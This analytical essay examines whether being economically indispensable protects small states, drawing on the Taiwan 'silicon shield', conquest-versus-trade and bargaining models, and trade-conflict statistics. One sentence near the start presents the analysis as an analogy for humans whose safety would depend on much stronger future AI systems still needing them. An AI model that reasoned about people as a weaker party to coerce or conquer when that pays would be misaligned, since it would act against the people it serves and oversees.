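# Economic Indispensability as Protection for Small States

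## How being needed might protect a weak state

During the Second World War, Germany bought iron ore from neutral Sweden, which had a far weaker army, while German troops occupied neighbouring Denmark and Norway. A strong state may prefer to buy ore even when it could seize the mines and stop paying. Soldiers would die in an invasion, the defenders might blow up the mines or the railway first, and miners might work badly for an occupier. If these drawbacks are serious enough, the ore helps to protect the weaker state.

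Small states have often counted on the idea that being economically indispensable will protect them. A state is indispensable if others would lose heavily without its goods, services or transit, and could not soon replace them. A country that exports a great deal of wheat is not indispensable if its customers can buy wheat elsewhere, and the only producer of some luxury is not indispensable either, because nobody would suffer much without it. The same question of whether being needed protects the weaker side arises for people if future AI systems become much stronger than them but still need things that people supply.

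Some governments pursue indispensability as a policy. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, in *Recommendations Toward Developing Japan's "Economic Security Strategy"* (2020), urged the country to increase the number of industries in which the rest of the world cannot do without it, a goal it called "strategic indispensability". The party paired this with "strategic autonomy", which means keeping the economy running without depending too much on anyone else. One country can want both, but the goals conflict once many governments adopt them, because each country that achieves autonomy needs its suppliers less.

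### Two routes to protection

Being needed could protect a weak state in two ways, and they depend on different customers.

An attacker may hold back because war would stop a supply that it wants for itself. Economists call this loss the opportunity cost of war, meaning the consumption a country would give up by fighting instead of staying at peace. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* traces the idea to Montesquieu, who argued in 1748 that commerce makes peoples depend on one another. The threat of this loss deters an attacker only if it uses the product, directly or through its suppliers, and expects fighting to interrupt the flow for longer than its stockpiles last. The attacker also has to care more about the loss than about what it hopes to win, which is doubtful when the quarrel concerns national unity or a rival's military bases.

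Alternatively, a protector may defend the weak state because it needs the supply. This can deter even an attacker that buys nothing from the weak state, but only if the attacker believes, before it invades, that the protector will fight. If the attacker wrongly expects no help to come, the weak state will be invaded before it is rescued.

Heavy trade alone may do little to convince an attacker that other countries would defend a weak state. Aydin (2010), in *The deterrent effects of economic integration*, examined militarized disputes between rival states after 1945. Outside powers were most likely to deter an attack on a trading partner when they both traded heavily with it and shared a regional trade institution with it. Aydin argues that countries trade for many practical reasons, and that most of a threatened state's customers would stay out of a war over it. Membership of a small trading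 bloc is a stronger signal to an attacker because it involves many joint projects and an expectation of future gains.

There is better evidence for the more basic claim that need can lead states to use military force. Bove and colleagues (2016), in *Oil above Water*, found that outsiders were more likely to intervene militarily in a civil war when the country had large oil reserves and when their own demand for oil was high. This is only partly reassuring for the government that owns the oil, because outsiders can back either side, and an oil importer needs the wells to keep running, whether or not the present government is in charge of them.

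The best-known version of this hope is the "silicon shield", the claim that the world's need for Taiwan's computer chips deters a Chinese attack or ensures outside help. The phrase goes back to the journalist Craig Addison. *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000) argued that Taiwan's electronics factories would make China hesitate and made American military action "highly probable". By May 2001, Addison was calling American intervention "certain" and announcing a book on the subject (Taipei Times, 2001).

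Addison's precedent was Kuwait, whose oil, on this reading, was the real reason an American-led coalition went to war with Iraq in 1991. But the coalition fought only after Iraq had invaded, so the oil may have brought Kuwait help without deterring the attack. According to Addison, Saddam Hussein had concluded that Western countries would not interfere.

Later versions of the shield argument usually combine both routes. The Taipei Times (2023) described the popular view that China would hold back for fear of destroying chips its economy needs, and that Taiwan's friends would defend the island partly to keep their supply. The two routes can conflict. The Diplomat's *Silicon Shield 2.0* (2024) warns that a breakdown of the chip supply would probably hurt the United States and its allies more than China. An attacker that stood to lose less might see the protector's dependence as a weakness to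 exploit.

### Why value can also invite attack

Any asset that gives other states a reason to defend a country can also give them a reason to invade it. The strength of that reason depends on what happens to the asset after the conqueror takes it.

An oilfield or a mine is a seizable asset, meaning that it keeps most of its value after conquest. The conqueror needs some engineers and labourers, but it can bring them in or force the existing ones to work. A cooperative asset loses most of its value under conquest because it depends on willing people, foreign suppliers or trust. A financial centre, for example, loses value because depositors can move their money abroad when an invasion begins. Most assets lie somewhere between, and the owner can change how seizable they are. A government can make its ore less valuable to a conqueror by planting explosives in the railway tunnels it travels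 through.

Skilled workers can strike, sabotage or leave, but invaders have still managed to exploit modern industry. *Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman, 1996) studied the German occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe. It concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and compelling the defeated to collaborate. A review in Times Higher Education, *Vassals can be good for you*, called this answer firm but heavily qualified: conquest is profitable in the limited sense that an invader can use the captured economy for its own purposes. The economies in the study also ran largely on coal, steel and farming. A factory that needs foreign software and spare parts every month would be harder to run by force, because foreigners could refuse to supply it.

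Dependence can provoke an attack even when the attacker does not want to own the asset. A supplier that a stronger state cannot replace has leverage over that state, and may use it in other disputes. *Economic Dependence, Political Leverage, and War* (Benson, Smith and Dong, 2024) models states that can grow dependent on one another over time, and finds that the resulting leverage may itself create incentives for war. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (Liu, 2026) argues similarly that the concentration of production in Taiwan gives other powers a reason to protect the island, but also to coerce it, build rival supply chains or secure control of its factories in advance.

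So greater value strengthens both the attacker's motive and the protector's. Battiston, Bizzarri and Franceschin (2025), in *Third-party interest, resource value, and the likelihood of conflict*, worked out which has the greater effect on the likelihood of conflict. In the simplest version of their model, a weak state owns a resource worth *v*, and a protector has access to it in peacetime. If the attacker strikes and nobody intervenes, it wins with probability *p*, so it expects to gain *pv*. The protector expects to lose the same amount by staying out. If the protector intervenes, the attacker is certain to lose. Each side has a random cost of fighting between zero and a maximum *M*, and both sides know these costs before they act.

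The attacker therefore strikes only when *pv* is larger than its own cost of fighting and smaller than the protector's. The probability of that is

(*pv*/*M*) × (1 − *pv*/*M*)

as long as *v* is below *M*/*p*, and zero above it. Suppose that *p* is one half and *M* is 100. A resource worth 20 then brings an attack 9% of the time. At a value of 100 the risk reaches its peak of 25%. At 180 it is back to 9%, and from 200 upwards there is no attack at all, because the protector would always come. In this model the dangerous position is to be moderately valuable.

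I would be a mistake to lean on the safe upper end, though.

The result depends on both sides drawing their costs from the same range. A protector an ocean away, facing an attacker with nuclear weapons, could easily face higher costs. If the protector's costs run up to 300 instead of 100, the same reasoning implies that a resource worth 200 has a two-in-three chance of bringing an attack, up from zero. Battiston and colleagues also built a fuller version, in which the resource helps pay for its owner's army and the outside power can side with the attacker. The risk of attack still rises and then falls as the resource becomes more valuable, provided the outside power's interest in it is strong enough.

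### What counts as protection

People who say a country's usefulness protected it may mean that no army invaded, that its government kept making its own decisions, or that its people stayed safe. A state can avoid invasion even when its government no longer makes its own decisions and its people are not safe.

A state can lose its independence of decision while its borders stay the same. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, defines "state death" as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier government and claimed no territory. Sometimes a threat is enough. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argued that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially vulnerable to being coerced out of existence. Even when the state survives, a customer with a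 large army can tell a supplier whom else it may sell to, or insist on buying with credit it may never repay. By accepting such terms, the supplier avoids invasion but gives up some of the freedom it wanted to defend.

Protecting a state does not necessarily protect its population. Fazal's example is Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, under the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko. The general norm against conquest kept the country's borders secure, so Mobutu did not need a strong army to defend them and could concentrate on extracting the country's resources for personal gain. Foreign demand does not correct this, because a buyer of copper needs the mine, the railway and enough people to run them, and has no commercial reason to care about anybody else in the country. Aydin notes that major powers have often intervened to protect their investments ahead of the governments they did business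 with.

### The trouble with arguing from survival

The most common argument that usefulness protects a state is a list of useful states that survived, but this is weak evidence because those states usually had other advantages too. Switzerland in 1940 had things that Germany wanted, but it also had the Alps and a large militia, and Germany had other enemies to deal with. Other survivors had allies or were lucky in what their neighbours wanted at the time.

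Survival is also common. By Fazal's count, about a quarter of all states suffered a violent death between 1816 and 1945, and on average one state disappeared every three years. The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as now, so about one state in 200 died each year. A state picked at random therefore had something like a 95% chance of lasting another decade, whether or not other countries needed its exports. Weak neighbours of an expanding power faced much worse odds, and they are the proper comparison for wartime Sweden. Even for them, weakness explains less than one might expect, since Fazal's 2004 study found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival.

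The problem gets worse after 1945, when, according to the same study, violent state death virtually ceased. Tonga has survived since its independence even though it supplies nothing that a great power needs. Oil or shipping is therefore not needed to explain why an oil exporter or a busy port survived over the same years. Scholars dispute how general the change was. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) could not reproduce the finding for sovereign states once it excluded the developed world, which matters here because many resource exporters are developing countries.

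Cases where economic ties failed to prevent an attack can also mislead. Aydin sets out an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that attackers can see in advance which states have powerful customers, so those whom such ties can deter never start a crisis. The crises on record therefore involve attackers who were unusually determined from the beginning. A historian who counts only crises will conclude that economic ties do not deter anyone, even if they have prevented dozens of wars. Trade statistics can mislead too, because firms prefer to trade where they expect peace, so peace may be causing the trade rather than the other way around.

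No single kind of evidence addresses all of these problems. A formal model can show whether the argument is consistent and which assumption would reverse it, as with the protector's costs above, but it cannot show how often real governments are in that position. Statistical studies cover hundreds of disputes and can control for distance, alliances and military strength, but they usually measure the volume of trade, which is a poor guide to whether a buyer could find another supplier. Archives offer the most direct evidence of motive, because they may contain the invasion plan and the reasons for shelving it. However, they exist for only a few cases, mostly old ones, and officials do not always write down their real reasons. Current cases such as Taiwan involve today's technology and armies, but their outcome is still open, and another year without an attack would not show whether the chips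 or something else is deterring China.

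## Models of when conquest pays better than trade

Suppose, for illustration, that an asset yields 100 a year and a strong state gains 30 a year by buying from its owner. Seizing the asset would cost that state 20 a year, counting the war, the occupation and foreign retaliation. If a share *s* of the output survives the invasion, the conqueror nets 100*s* − 20 a year, so conquest pays better than trade when *s* exceeds one half.

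On these numbers, an oilfield that keeps 80% of its output after conquest is worth taking, because it would bring in 60 a year, twice the gain from trade. If the conqueror took a chip plant that kept only 10%, it would lose 10 a year on the plant and also give up the 30 from trade.

If the output and the gain from trade both grow while the cost of conquest stays at 20, the break-even share falls towards 30%, but never below it, because the buyer already gets 30% of the output in peacetime. An asset that would keep 40% of its output after conquest is not worth seizing when it yields 100, but is worth seizing once it yields more than 200. The chip plant is not worth seizing at any size. As far as this motive goes, growing more valuable is therefore dangerous only for a state whose asset would keep more than 30% of its output after conquest.

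### Denial by destruction

The owner can deliberately lower the surviving share by threatening to wreck the asset so that an invader gains nothing from taking it, a strategy called denial by destruction. The threat can work even if destruction is not certain. If the oilfield would otherwise keep 80% of its output, a 40% chance of total destruction lowers the expected share to 48%, and conquest no longer pays.

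A threat to demolish the oilfield is weaker if the conqueror can repair it. If the conqueror plans to hold the field for 20 years and the demolition stops production for the first three, the average surviving share is still 68%. The field would have to stand idle for seven and a half years before the share fell to one half. Denial therefore works best for assets that take very long to rebuild, or that nobody can rebuild without foreign help.

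A state's threat to destroy a valuable asset if invaded is hard to make believable. Once the invasion has begun, the threat has failed to deter it, and the government must decide whether to ruin something its own people live on. An invader who offers to let everyone keep their jobs can hope that the government will hesitate. The threat is more convincing if the population expects to gain little from the asset under occupation. It also helps if the explosives are already in place and local officers have standing orders to use them, as in Switzerland's plans for its Alpine railway tunnels. The attacker has to know about these preparations to be deterred by them, but the more it knows, the more easily it can seize the charges in a surprise attack.

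Even a believable threat to destroy the asset deters only some attacks. No government would blow up its main industry over a border village, so an attacker can make a series of small demands instead. An attacker that wants the territory for other reasons may not mind losing the asset. Destroying the asset also removes a protector's economic reason to intervene, which is a problem for a state that counts on being rescued for its oil.

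Some assets disappear without a government order. When Iraqi forces searched the bank computers in Kuwait City in August 1990, they found that the money had already left by electronic transfer, according to the political scientist Richard Rosecrance, cited in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks 1999). This kind of denial is more credible because depositors who move their money abroad are protecting themselves and need not sacrifice anything for the state.

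### Why dispersed production is hard to capture

Peter Liberman studied occupied economies and argued that a ruthless conqueror can make the population work. Brooks accepted much of this but pointed out that such a study leaves out countries that fight hard enough to avoid occupation. Brooks also argued that a conqueror may now gain little from an advanced economy even if nobody resists.

Conquest pays less than it once did mainly because companies have spread production across borders. A conqueror that took a country with a car industry could once expect to get nearly everything needed to build a car. If the engine now comes from one country, the body panels from a second and the suspension from a third, the conqueror may capture only a transmission factory. To make cars, it must pay to build the missing plants, convert existing ones or buy the parts abroad. It can try to sell transmissions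 to the old customers, but they have good reasons to look elsewhere. The factory might be bombed in a counterattack, sanctions might stop deliveries, and the new rulers might confiscate whatever foreign firms own. A foreign parent company would also stop investing in the plant, which would soon fall behind.

Brooks expected similar trouble in industries that depend on research. Investors put less money into risky inventions under a ruler who can take the proceeds. A conqueror also has to supervise workers to prevent shirking and sabotage, but an idle engineer is harder to spot than an idle miner because an engineer who seems to be doing nothing may be solving a problem. Close supervision would also slow innovation. Alliances between firms add to the difficulty because a technology may exist only through the joint work of companies in several countries.

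However, Brooks's argument helps an indispensable state less than an ordinary one, because it relies on foreign customers being able to leave, and an indispensable state's customers cannot do so quickly. Brooks concedes that a conqueror could have significant leverage over the price if it held a very important stage of production with few alternative sources. A plant is therefore more valuable to a conqueror if foreigners need its products, but less valuable if it needs foreign parts and software to keep running. The most advanced factories often meet both conditions, so the outcome depends on whether the suppliers can hold out longer than the buyers.

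Peaceful alternatives to conquest have also improved. American companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations by 1989, and Brooks argued that this left the United States with no reason to conquer Canada. In the opening calculation, foreign investment raises the strong state's gain from peace above 30. The drawback for the weaker state is that foreigners end up owning much of its industry.

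Brooks limited these claims to the most advanced economies and acknowledged that there were too few cases for a strong test. The claims are of little use for explaining the position of an oil exporter. *Crude Calculations* (Coe and Markowitz 2021) tries to explain why powerful countries no longer conquer states with easily extractable wealth. A more productive country needs fewer soldiers and machines to win, but it gives up more by taking each of them out of the civilian economy. The second effect is larger if most innovation is civilian, as it has been since at least 1950.

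Coe and Markowitz estimated what it would cost the United States and Iraq, whose productivity differs greatly, to conquer the Persian Gulf's oil and gas reserves. They concluded that conquest is generally unprofitable for today's high-productivity states. The 20 a year in the opening calculation is therefore higher for a rich attacker than for a poor one, and an oil exporter has more to fear from a poor neighbour with a large army than from a rich customer.

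### Expectations and leverage

Gains from trade deter a buyer from conquest only while the buyer expects them to continue. For example, conquest might leave an asset producing 40% of its former output, worth 20 a year to the conqueror, while trade would bring in 30 a year if it continued and nothing if it stopped. Once the buyer thinks the chance of continued supply is below two-thirds, conquest has the higher expected value, even if the asset and the armies have not changed.

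Copeland's general theory in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) is that dependence on trade encourages peace while leaders expect trade to last. When their expectations turn negative, they fear losing raw materials and markets and have more reason to start a crisis. Snyder's review of the book, *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2015), describes the theory as an attempt to reconcile the liberal argument about the cost of lost trade with the realist view that dependence makes states vulnerable, so they may try to seize what they need. Japan's dependence on imported oil in 1941 is a standard example of this danger.

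Logically, the theory seems to add little to the older argument, since the opportunity cost of war was always a future loss. But it matters for how one reads trade figures, because two buyers with identical imports today may have opposite expectations about next year. It also matters for how a weak supplier should behave. Threatening an embargo may remind a customer how much it needs the goods, but it gives the customer a reason to seize the source before the embargo starts. Promising uninterrupted supply is safer, though it gives up most of the bargaining power that comes with being indispensable.

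The economist Albert Hirschman had considered the opposite danger, that the stronger side would use trade as a weapon. His *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) examined unequal economic relations between countries and how governments could manipulate them, as he recalled in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978). Suppose two countries each gain 10 a year from trading with one another, but one has an income of 100 and the other 2,000. Ending the trade would cost the small country 10% of its income and the large one 0.5%. The large country can therefore threaten to stop buying unless the small one changes its foreign policy, a threat the small country would find much harder to make in return.

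Indispensability reduces this imbalance without necessarily removing it. A steelmaking country may need two years to replace a mine's ore, while the mining country has no other buyer and imports its food from the steelmaking country. The large country can also improve its position over time through a second source of power, which Hirschman called the "supply effect". Barry Eichengreen's column for interest.co.nz explains this as using trade to stockpile resources and shift purchases towards reliable partners. This makes the buyer less vulnerable with every shipment, while the seller may become more dependent on the sales.

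### Why negotiations fail, and what peace costs

War should be avoidable even when conquest would pay. If seizing the oilfield would bring the buyer 60 a year, the owner could cut prices until trade was worth slightly more than 60 to the buyer. The owner would then keep nearly 40 a year instead of losing everything. Such a deal exists whenever war would leave the two countries poorer in total, so a theory of war has to explain why governments sometimes fail to reach one.

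In *The Fragmentation Paradox*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) use a bargaining model to explain when conquest pays better than trade. They restate the model in simpler units in *Can sanctions deter wars?* (2026). Two countries have a dispute, which may be about anything. The opportunity cost of war is *A* for the small state and *B* for the attacker.

Both governments know *A* and *B*, but each leader also has private information about how the war would go. For example, the attacker's generals may have promised an easy victory. In the model, this information lowers a leader's true cost of war below *A* or *B* by an amount the other side cannot see. It can make one side prefer war, although the two countries together always lose from fighting. *η* (eta) measures how widely these private assessments can vary.

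The leaders may choose any form of negotiation, from an ultimatum to repeated meetings, and either can walk out. The best procedure available to them can be written as a simple game:

1. Each leader announces a cost of war, which is negative if the leader claims that war would be a gain.
2. If the two announcements add up to more than zero, peace holds, and the leader who announced the higher cost concedes half the difference to the other.
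3. If they add up to less than zero, the talks end and the countries fight.

A leader who admits that war would be a disaster has to concede more. Each side therefore has a reason to understate its losses or exaggerate its gains, and if both go too far, the talks fail. Suppose *η* is 10, *A* is 8 and *B* is 1. The small state's leader privately expects to lose 4 in a war, and the attacker's leader expects to gain 2. Any concession between 2 and 4 would leave both better off than fighting. But if both leaders make the announcements that Mayer and colleagues show to be optimal, the small state's leader admits to a loss of only about 3.1, while the attacker's leader claims a gain of 3.25. No concession satisfies both claims, so the two states go to war.

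Averaging over all the private information that the leaders might have gives the probability of peace:

min((*A* + *B*)²/*η*², 1)

When the talks succeed, the average concession is

(*A* − *B*)/2

and the side with more to lose pays it. The sum of the two costs determines how likely peace is, while the difference between them determines who pays for it. Individual concessions can be larger or smaller than the average, depending on what each leader privately believes.

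In the example, peace has a probability of 0.81, and the small state concedes 3.5 on average. If the attacker comes to need the small state more, so that *B* rises from 1 to 2, peace becomes certain, but the small state still concedes 3. With *A* fixed at 8 and *η* at 10, other values of *B* give the following results.

| Attacker's opportunity cost of war (*B*) | Probability of peace | Small state's average concession |
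|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4 |
| 1 | 81% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 3 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.5 |
| 8 | 100% | 0 |

Being needed can therefore prevent war without preserving autonomy. The risk of invasion disappears once *B* reaches 2, but the concessions end only when the attacker would lose as much from war as the small state would. The small state's expected loss, including both concessions and the wars that occur when talks fail, is about 3.7 when *B* is 1 and 3 when *B* is 2. Removing the risk of war reduces the expected loss by less than a fifth.

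In the 2025 version, Mayer and colleagues allow the concession to include money, control over territory, access to natural resources or a strategic waterway, and national prestige. A small state might hand over part of the asset that made it valuable, or let the stronger country decide its foreign policy. Thoenig (2024) argues in *Trade in the shadow of war* that such concessions can be large even when war is extremely unlikely.

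The small state could try to regain its freedom by depending less on its rival. If *A* falls from 8 to 6 while *B* stays at 2, the average concession drops from 3 to 2, but the probability of peace drops from 100% to 64%. This is the paradox in the title of the 2025 paper, whose estimates for the United States and China and for Russia and Ukraine show the same trade-off. Making the attacker more dependent raises the chance of peace and also lowers the concession.

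It may be difficult to raise *B* very far through trade, because both opportunity costs also include deaths and destruction, which fall mostly on the country where the fighting takes place. Still, Thoenig cites an estimate by the economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor that lost trade raised the cost of the Second World War to the countries fighting it by roughly a third. But an invader whose cities are out of danger may have a low opportunity cost of war even if it values its victim's exports.

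### What the bargaining model leaves out

In the basic model, the reason for the dispute has no effect on the result. This is implausible when the attacker's leaders believe that the small state's territory is rightfully theirs, or that its form of government threatens their own, because they may be willing to give up a great deal of consumption for victory. Mayer and colleagues consider a similar case in an extension, where an autocrat gets personal satisfaction from waging war. If the other side knows this, it works like a reduction in *B*. In the example, an autocrat who valued war at 2 would cancel out the attacker's entire opportunity cost, lowering the probability of peace from 100% back to 64% and raising the concession from 3 to 4.

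The leaders in the basic model also care about the consumption of the average citizen. A dictator who will be personally spared from shortages may count only half of the country's losses, so a national loss of 2 affects his decision only as much as a loss of 1 would. The losses may even fall on the dictator's opponents. Lobbies can push for peace or war, depending on whether the industries that profit from peace have more influence than those that profit from war.

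The basic model also leaves out the capture of assets. Mayer and colleagues add it in another extension, where the winner takes all of a contested prize. This does not change the probability of peace, because one side's potential gain equals the other's potential loss. The side with the stronger army receives a larger concession.

That result assumes the prize keeps its full value when it changes hands. Suppose instead that the attacker is sure to win an asset worth *V*, but only the share *s* survives. Conquest then adds *V* to the small state's loss and takes *sV* off the attacker's, so their combined loss rises by (1 − *s*)*V*. An asset that conquest would ruin therefore makes peace more likely, which agrees with the opening calculation. But the average concession also rises, by (1 + *s*)*V*/2. Denial by destruction can reduce *s* to zero, but even then the small state concedes on average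 *V*/2 more than it would without the asset, because the attacker knows it has more to lose.

The model also leaves out how disputes start. In the example where peace is certain, the attacker receives a concession worth 3 on average every time a dispute arises, so it has a reason to start more of them. A concession may also make the next demand harder to resist, for instance if the small state gives up a mountain pass or a port.

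Finally, the model has no protector, because Mayer and colleagues treat all other countries as neutral in the negotiations. Their 2026 paper allows other countries to threaten sanctions. Such a threat raises *B* only if the attacker believes it beforehand and would avoid the sanctions by keeping the peace. Sanctions that apply in any case make the attacker poorer in peace as well as in war, so they do not raise *B*. They can even reduce it, because a country that has already lost its foreign trade has less to lose by fighting. A small state's customers could use conditional threats to protect it without sending soldiers, if they were willing to bear the cost of the sanctions.

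The model is more useful for comparing situations than for predicting how likely a particular war is. Nobody can observe *η* directly, so Mayer and colleagues choose a value that makes peace certain in a starting year, then calculate how changes in trade would alter the odds of peace. With the same trade, a small state with *A* at 8 and *B* at 2 would be certain of peace if *η* were 10 but would have a 69% chance of it if *η* were 12.

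## Statistical studies of trade, resources and war

Most statistical work on trade and war draws on Correlates of War, an academic project that lists militarized disputes between states and grades them by severity. Shows of force, such as mobilizations and border violations, are level 3. Blockades, attacks and seizures of territory are level 4. War, which requires at least 1,000 combat deaths within a year, is level 5. The data cover only the disputes themselves, because nobody can observe what leaders privately believe about a coming war.

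Simply comparing trade and disputes across pairs of countries does not show whether trade prevents conflict. Neighbours both trade more and fight more than distant countries, so a researcher who ignores distance may conclude that trade causes war. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) makes this criticism of earlier work by the political scientist Katherine Barbieri, who had found more conflict between trading partners. Even after accounting for distance, countries at peace may trade more because they are at peace.

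### Cheaper air freight as a natural experiment

To separate cause from effect, researchers need something that changes trade for reasons unrelated to politics. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of air freight for this purpose, with data on country pairs worldwide from 1962 to 2014.

Long-range jets, dedicated cargo planes and hub airports made air freight much cheaper. The technology was available everywhere, but it helped some pairs of countries far more than others. According to CSIS, a ship from Lithuania to Iraq has to travel 14,000 kilometres through the Suez Canal, while the direct air route is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so cheaper flights made little difference to trade between them.

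The researchers use the gap between a pair of countries' sea and air distances, combined with the worldwide progress of aviation, to predict how much extra trade the pair should have gained. They then check whether conflict fell more among pairs with a large predicted gain. Warmer relations cannot explain the predicted gain, because they do not change the distances between countries. If conflict did fall more among those pairs, trade is the likely reason.

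Feng and colleagues found that doubling the trade between two countries reduces their probability of militarized conflict by about 30%. Conflicts that did occur were less intense, and governments were less likely to regard each other as threatening rivals. The effects were largest in East and Southeast Asia. A separate test produced the same result using the Soviet Union's opening of its airspace in 1985, which suddenly shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia and raised trade between the countries at either end.

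The method's weak point is that planes also carry passengers. If tourists, students and diplomats reduce hostility too, the estimated effect of trade includes some of theirs. Feng and colleagues report that the result survives checks for many other explanations, but passengers and cargo benefit from the same short routes, so their effects are hard to separate. The estimate also reflects trade in the light, valuable goods that air freight encouraged, so it applies better to electronics than to iron ore.

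Although a 30% reduction is large for a statistical study, it is modest for a government that fears invasion. A small state with a 1% chance of being attacked each year has a 26% chance of being attacked at least once in 30 years. If the estimate applied to that state, doubling its trade with the potential attacker would lower the 30-year risk to 19%. If each further doubling had the same effect, trade would have to grow almost ninetyfold to cut the annual risk by 90%.

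### Trade with everyone else

A country that trades with the whole world loses less by fighting any one partner. Martin and colleagues therefore measured how much each pair of countries traded with each other and with everyone else. Their data contain almost 224,000 observations from 1950 to 2000, each covering one pair in one year. They used trade figures from four years earlier, so that the outbreak of a dispute could not have reduced them. They also controlled for distance, alliances, democracy, voting at the United Nations and 20 years of previous disputes.

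They then used their estimates to calculate how likely disputes would have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. The average probability of a dispute between countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart is as follows.

| Trade in 2000 | Probability of a dispute in the year |
|---|---|
| As it actually was | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with other countries at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
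| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

Growing trade between neighbouring countries reduced the risk of conflict between them, but their growing trade with other countries increased it by more. Together, the two changes raised the risk by about a fifth. Globalization made little difference to the risk between countries further apart.

A state that hopes to be indispensable may double its exports to a dangerous neighbour while the neighbour's other imports triple. The trade statistics would then show a closer relationship, even though the neighbour could now replace the state as a supplier more easily.

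The evidence is stronger for the harmful effect of trade with other countries, which survived nearly every check that Martin and colleagues tried. The protective effect of trade within the pair was only weakly significant in their preferred estimate, and it disappeared when they compared each pair with its own past. They attributed this to unreliable trade figures for countries in conflict. The air-freight study provides stronger evidence on the protective effect because it does not rely on variation in trade caused by politics.

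Lee and Pyun, in *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?*, studied the same half-century with 243,225 observations. They agreed that trade between two countries promotes peace, especially between neighbours. Unlike Martin and colleagues, they found that global openness also promotes peace, and does so more for countries far apart. But the preferred estimates of Martin and colleagues imply that the harmful effect of openness shrinks with distance and reverses at roughly 3,000 kilometres. The disagreement is therefore mainly about neighbours, which are the countries most likely to fight.

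These arguments all assume that fighting interrupts trade for long enough to hurt. Martin and colleagues found that a conflict significantly raises the cost of trade between the two opponents, but not of their trade with other countries. An aggressor could therefore expect to lose its victim's goods but keep most of its other suppliers, unless those suppliers imposed sanctions. Trade can also recover quickly when there is another route. *Come sail your ships around me* found that after the Houthi attacks on Red Sea shipping, trade between the countries most reliant on the Suez Canal fell sharply, then rebounded within months.

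An average effect may also hide two very different kinds of relationship. Adolph, Kohler and Müller (2025), in *Geopolitical Conflict and Trade*, argue that a pair of countries tends to settle into either heavy trade with little risk of disruption or light trade with a high risk. In data from 1966 to 2015, pairs tended to move towards one of these extremes. If this is right, a small state that trades moderately with a rival cannot count on that trade staying at the same level. A quarrel that frightens away a few firms could start a decline in which lower trade raises the risk of disruption, and the higher risk reduces trade further.

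### Which goods deter an attack

The studies so far add up the value of all goods, so a billion dollars of wheat counts the same as a billion dollars of machine parts. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence*, argue that the type of good matters because an invader cannot seize inputs that come from a third country, a point Brooks also made. They expect trade through complex international supply chains to deter escalation far more than ordinary trade does.

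Pham and Scholten tested this on international crises using qualitative comparative analysis, a method partway between case studies and statistics. The researcher records whether each case has certain features, then looks for combinations that regularly accompany an outcome, here escalation. They concluded that complex supply chains promote peace on the whole and that bringing production home can make conflict more likely. They illustrate the mechanism with Taiwan's semiconductors.

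The method suits questions where several conditions have to combine, but it does not produce an effect size to compare with the 30% from air freight. Its results can also change with where the researcher sets the threshold for a "complex" supply chain. The sample contains only crises, so it leaves out the clearest successes of deterrence, but that should have made a deterrent effect harder to find.

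### Simulated wars between particular countries

Regressions average over thousands of pairs of countries, but a government is usually worried about one pair. Mayer and colleagues put real trade data into their bargaining model to study two specific pairs: Russia and Ukraine, and the United States and China. The resulting probabilities come from the model and can't be checked against observed frequencies, because each pair has only one history.

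The modelled war between Russia and Ukraine is based on the one that began in 2022. It reduces Ukraine's output by 31% and Russia's by 0.16%, because the fighting takes place in Ukraine. Ukraine loses almost 2% of its labour force and Russia 1.4%. Trade between the two falls by 85% and their trade with other countries by 15%, which are historical averages for countries at war. The model calculates how much consumption each side would have lost if this war had broken out in any given year from 1995 to 2021.

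To turn these losses into probabilities, Mayer and colleagues assumed that peace was certain in 1995. Russia, Britain and the United States had just given Ukraine security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum in exchange for its joining the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia and bought more from the European Union. In the model, this shift reduced what Ukraine would lose in a war by nearly two percentage points of consumption. It also raised the probability of war by more than five percentage points, leaving a 94% chance of peace in 2021.

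The 94% figure depends heavily on the assumed chance of peace in 1995. If that chance had been 90% instead of 100%, the same trade data would imply about 85% in 2021. The change over time depends less on this assumption, since the probability of war would still have risen by five or six points.

A harder problem is that the model shows almost no danger of war in 2014, when Russia took Crimea. Ukraine gave up the peninsula with little fighting but had not agreed to the annexation, so the episode is hard to treat as a concession. The annexation also caused trade to collapse. The simulation describes how less trade affects the risk of war but leaves out the hostility that reduced the trade.

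The exercise also provides little evidence on whether being needed protects a small state. The risk rose mainly because Ukraine had less to lose, and so less reason to make concessions. Russia's need for Ukrainian goods hardly affects the result, and Ukraine's share of Russian imports had been shrinking since the early 2000s. The sanctions part of the exercise does raise the attacker's losses. If other countries had credibly threatened in 2021 to impose the sanctions they adopted in 2022, the simulated chance of peace would have been 97.5%. With the wider 2024 package, it would have been close to 100%.

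Mayer and colleagues assumed that a conventional war between the United States and China would reduce output in both countries by 13%. The American loss from such a war would have been greatest in 2014, at 14.4% of consumption. Even at that peak, lost trade accounted for only about 1.3 points, and damage from the war itself accounted for the rest. Trade can still change a close decision, but it is a small part of what either government would risk.

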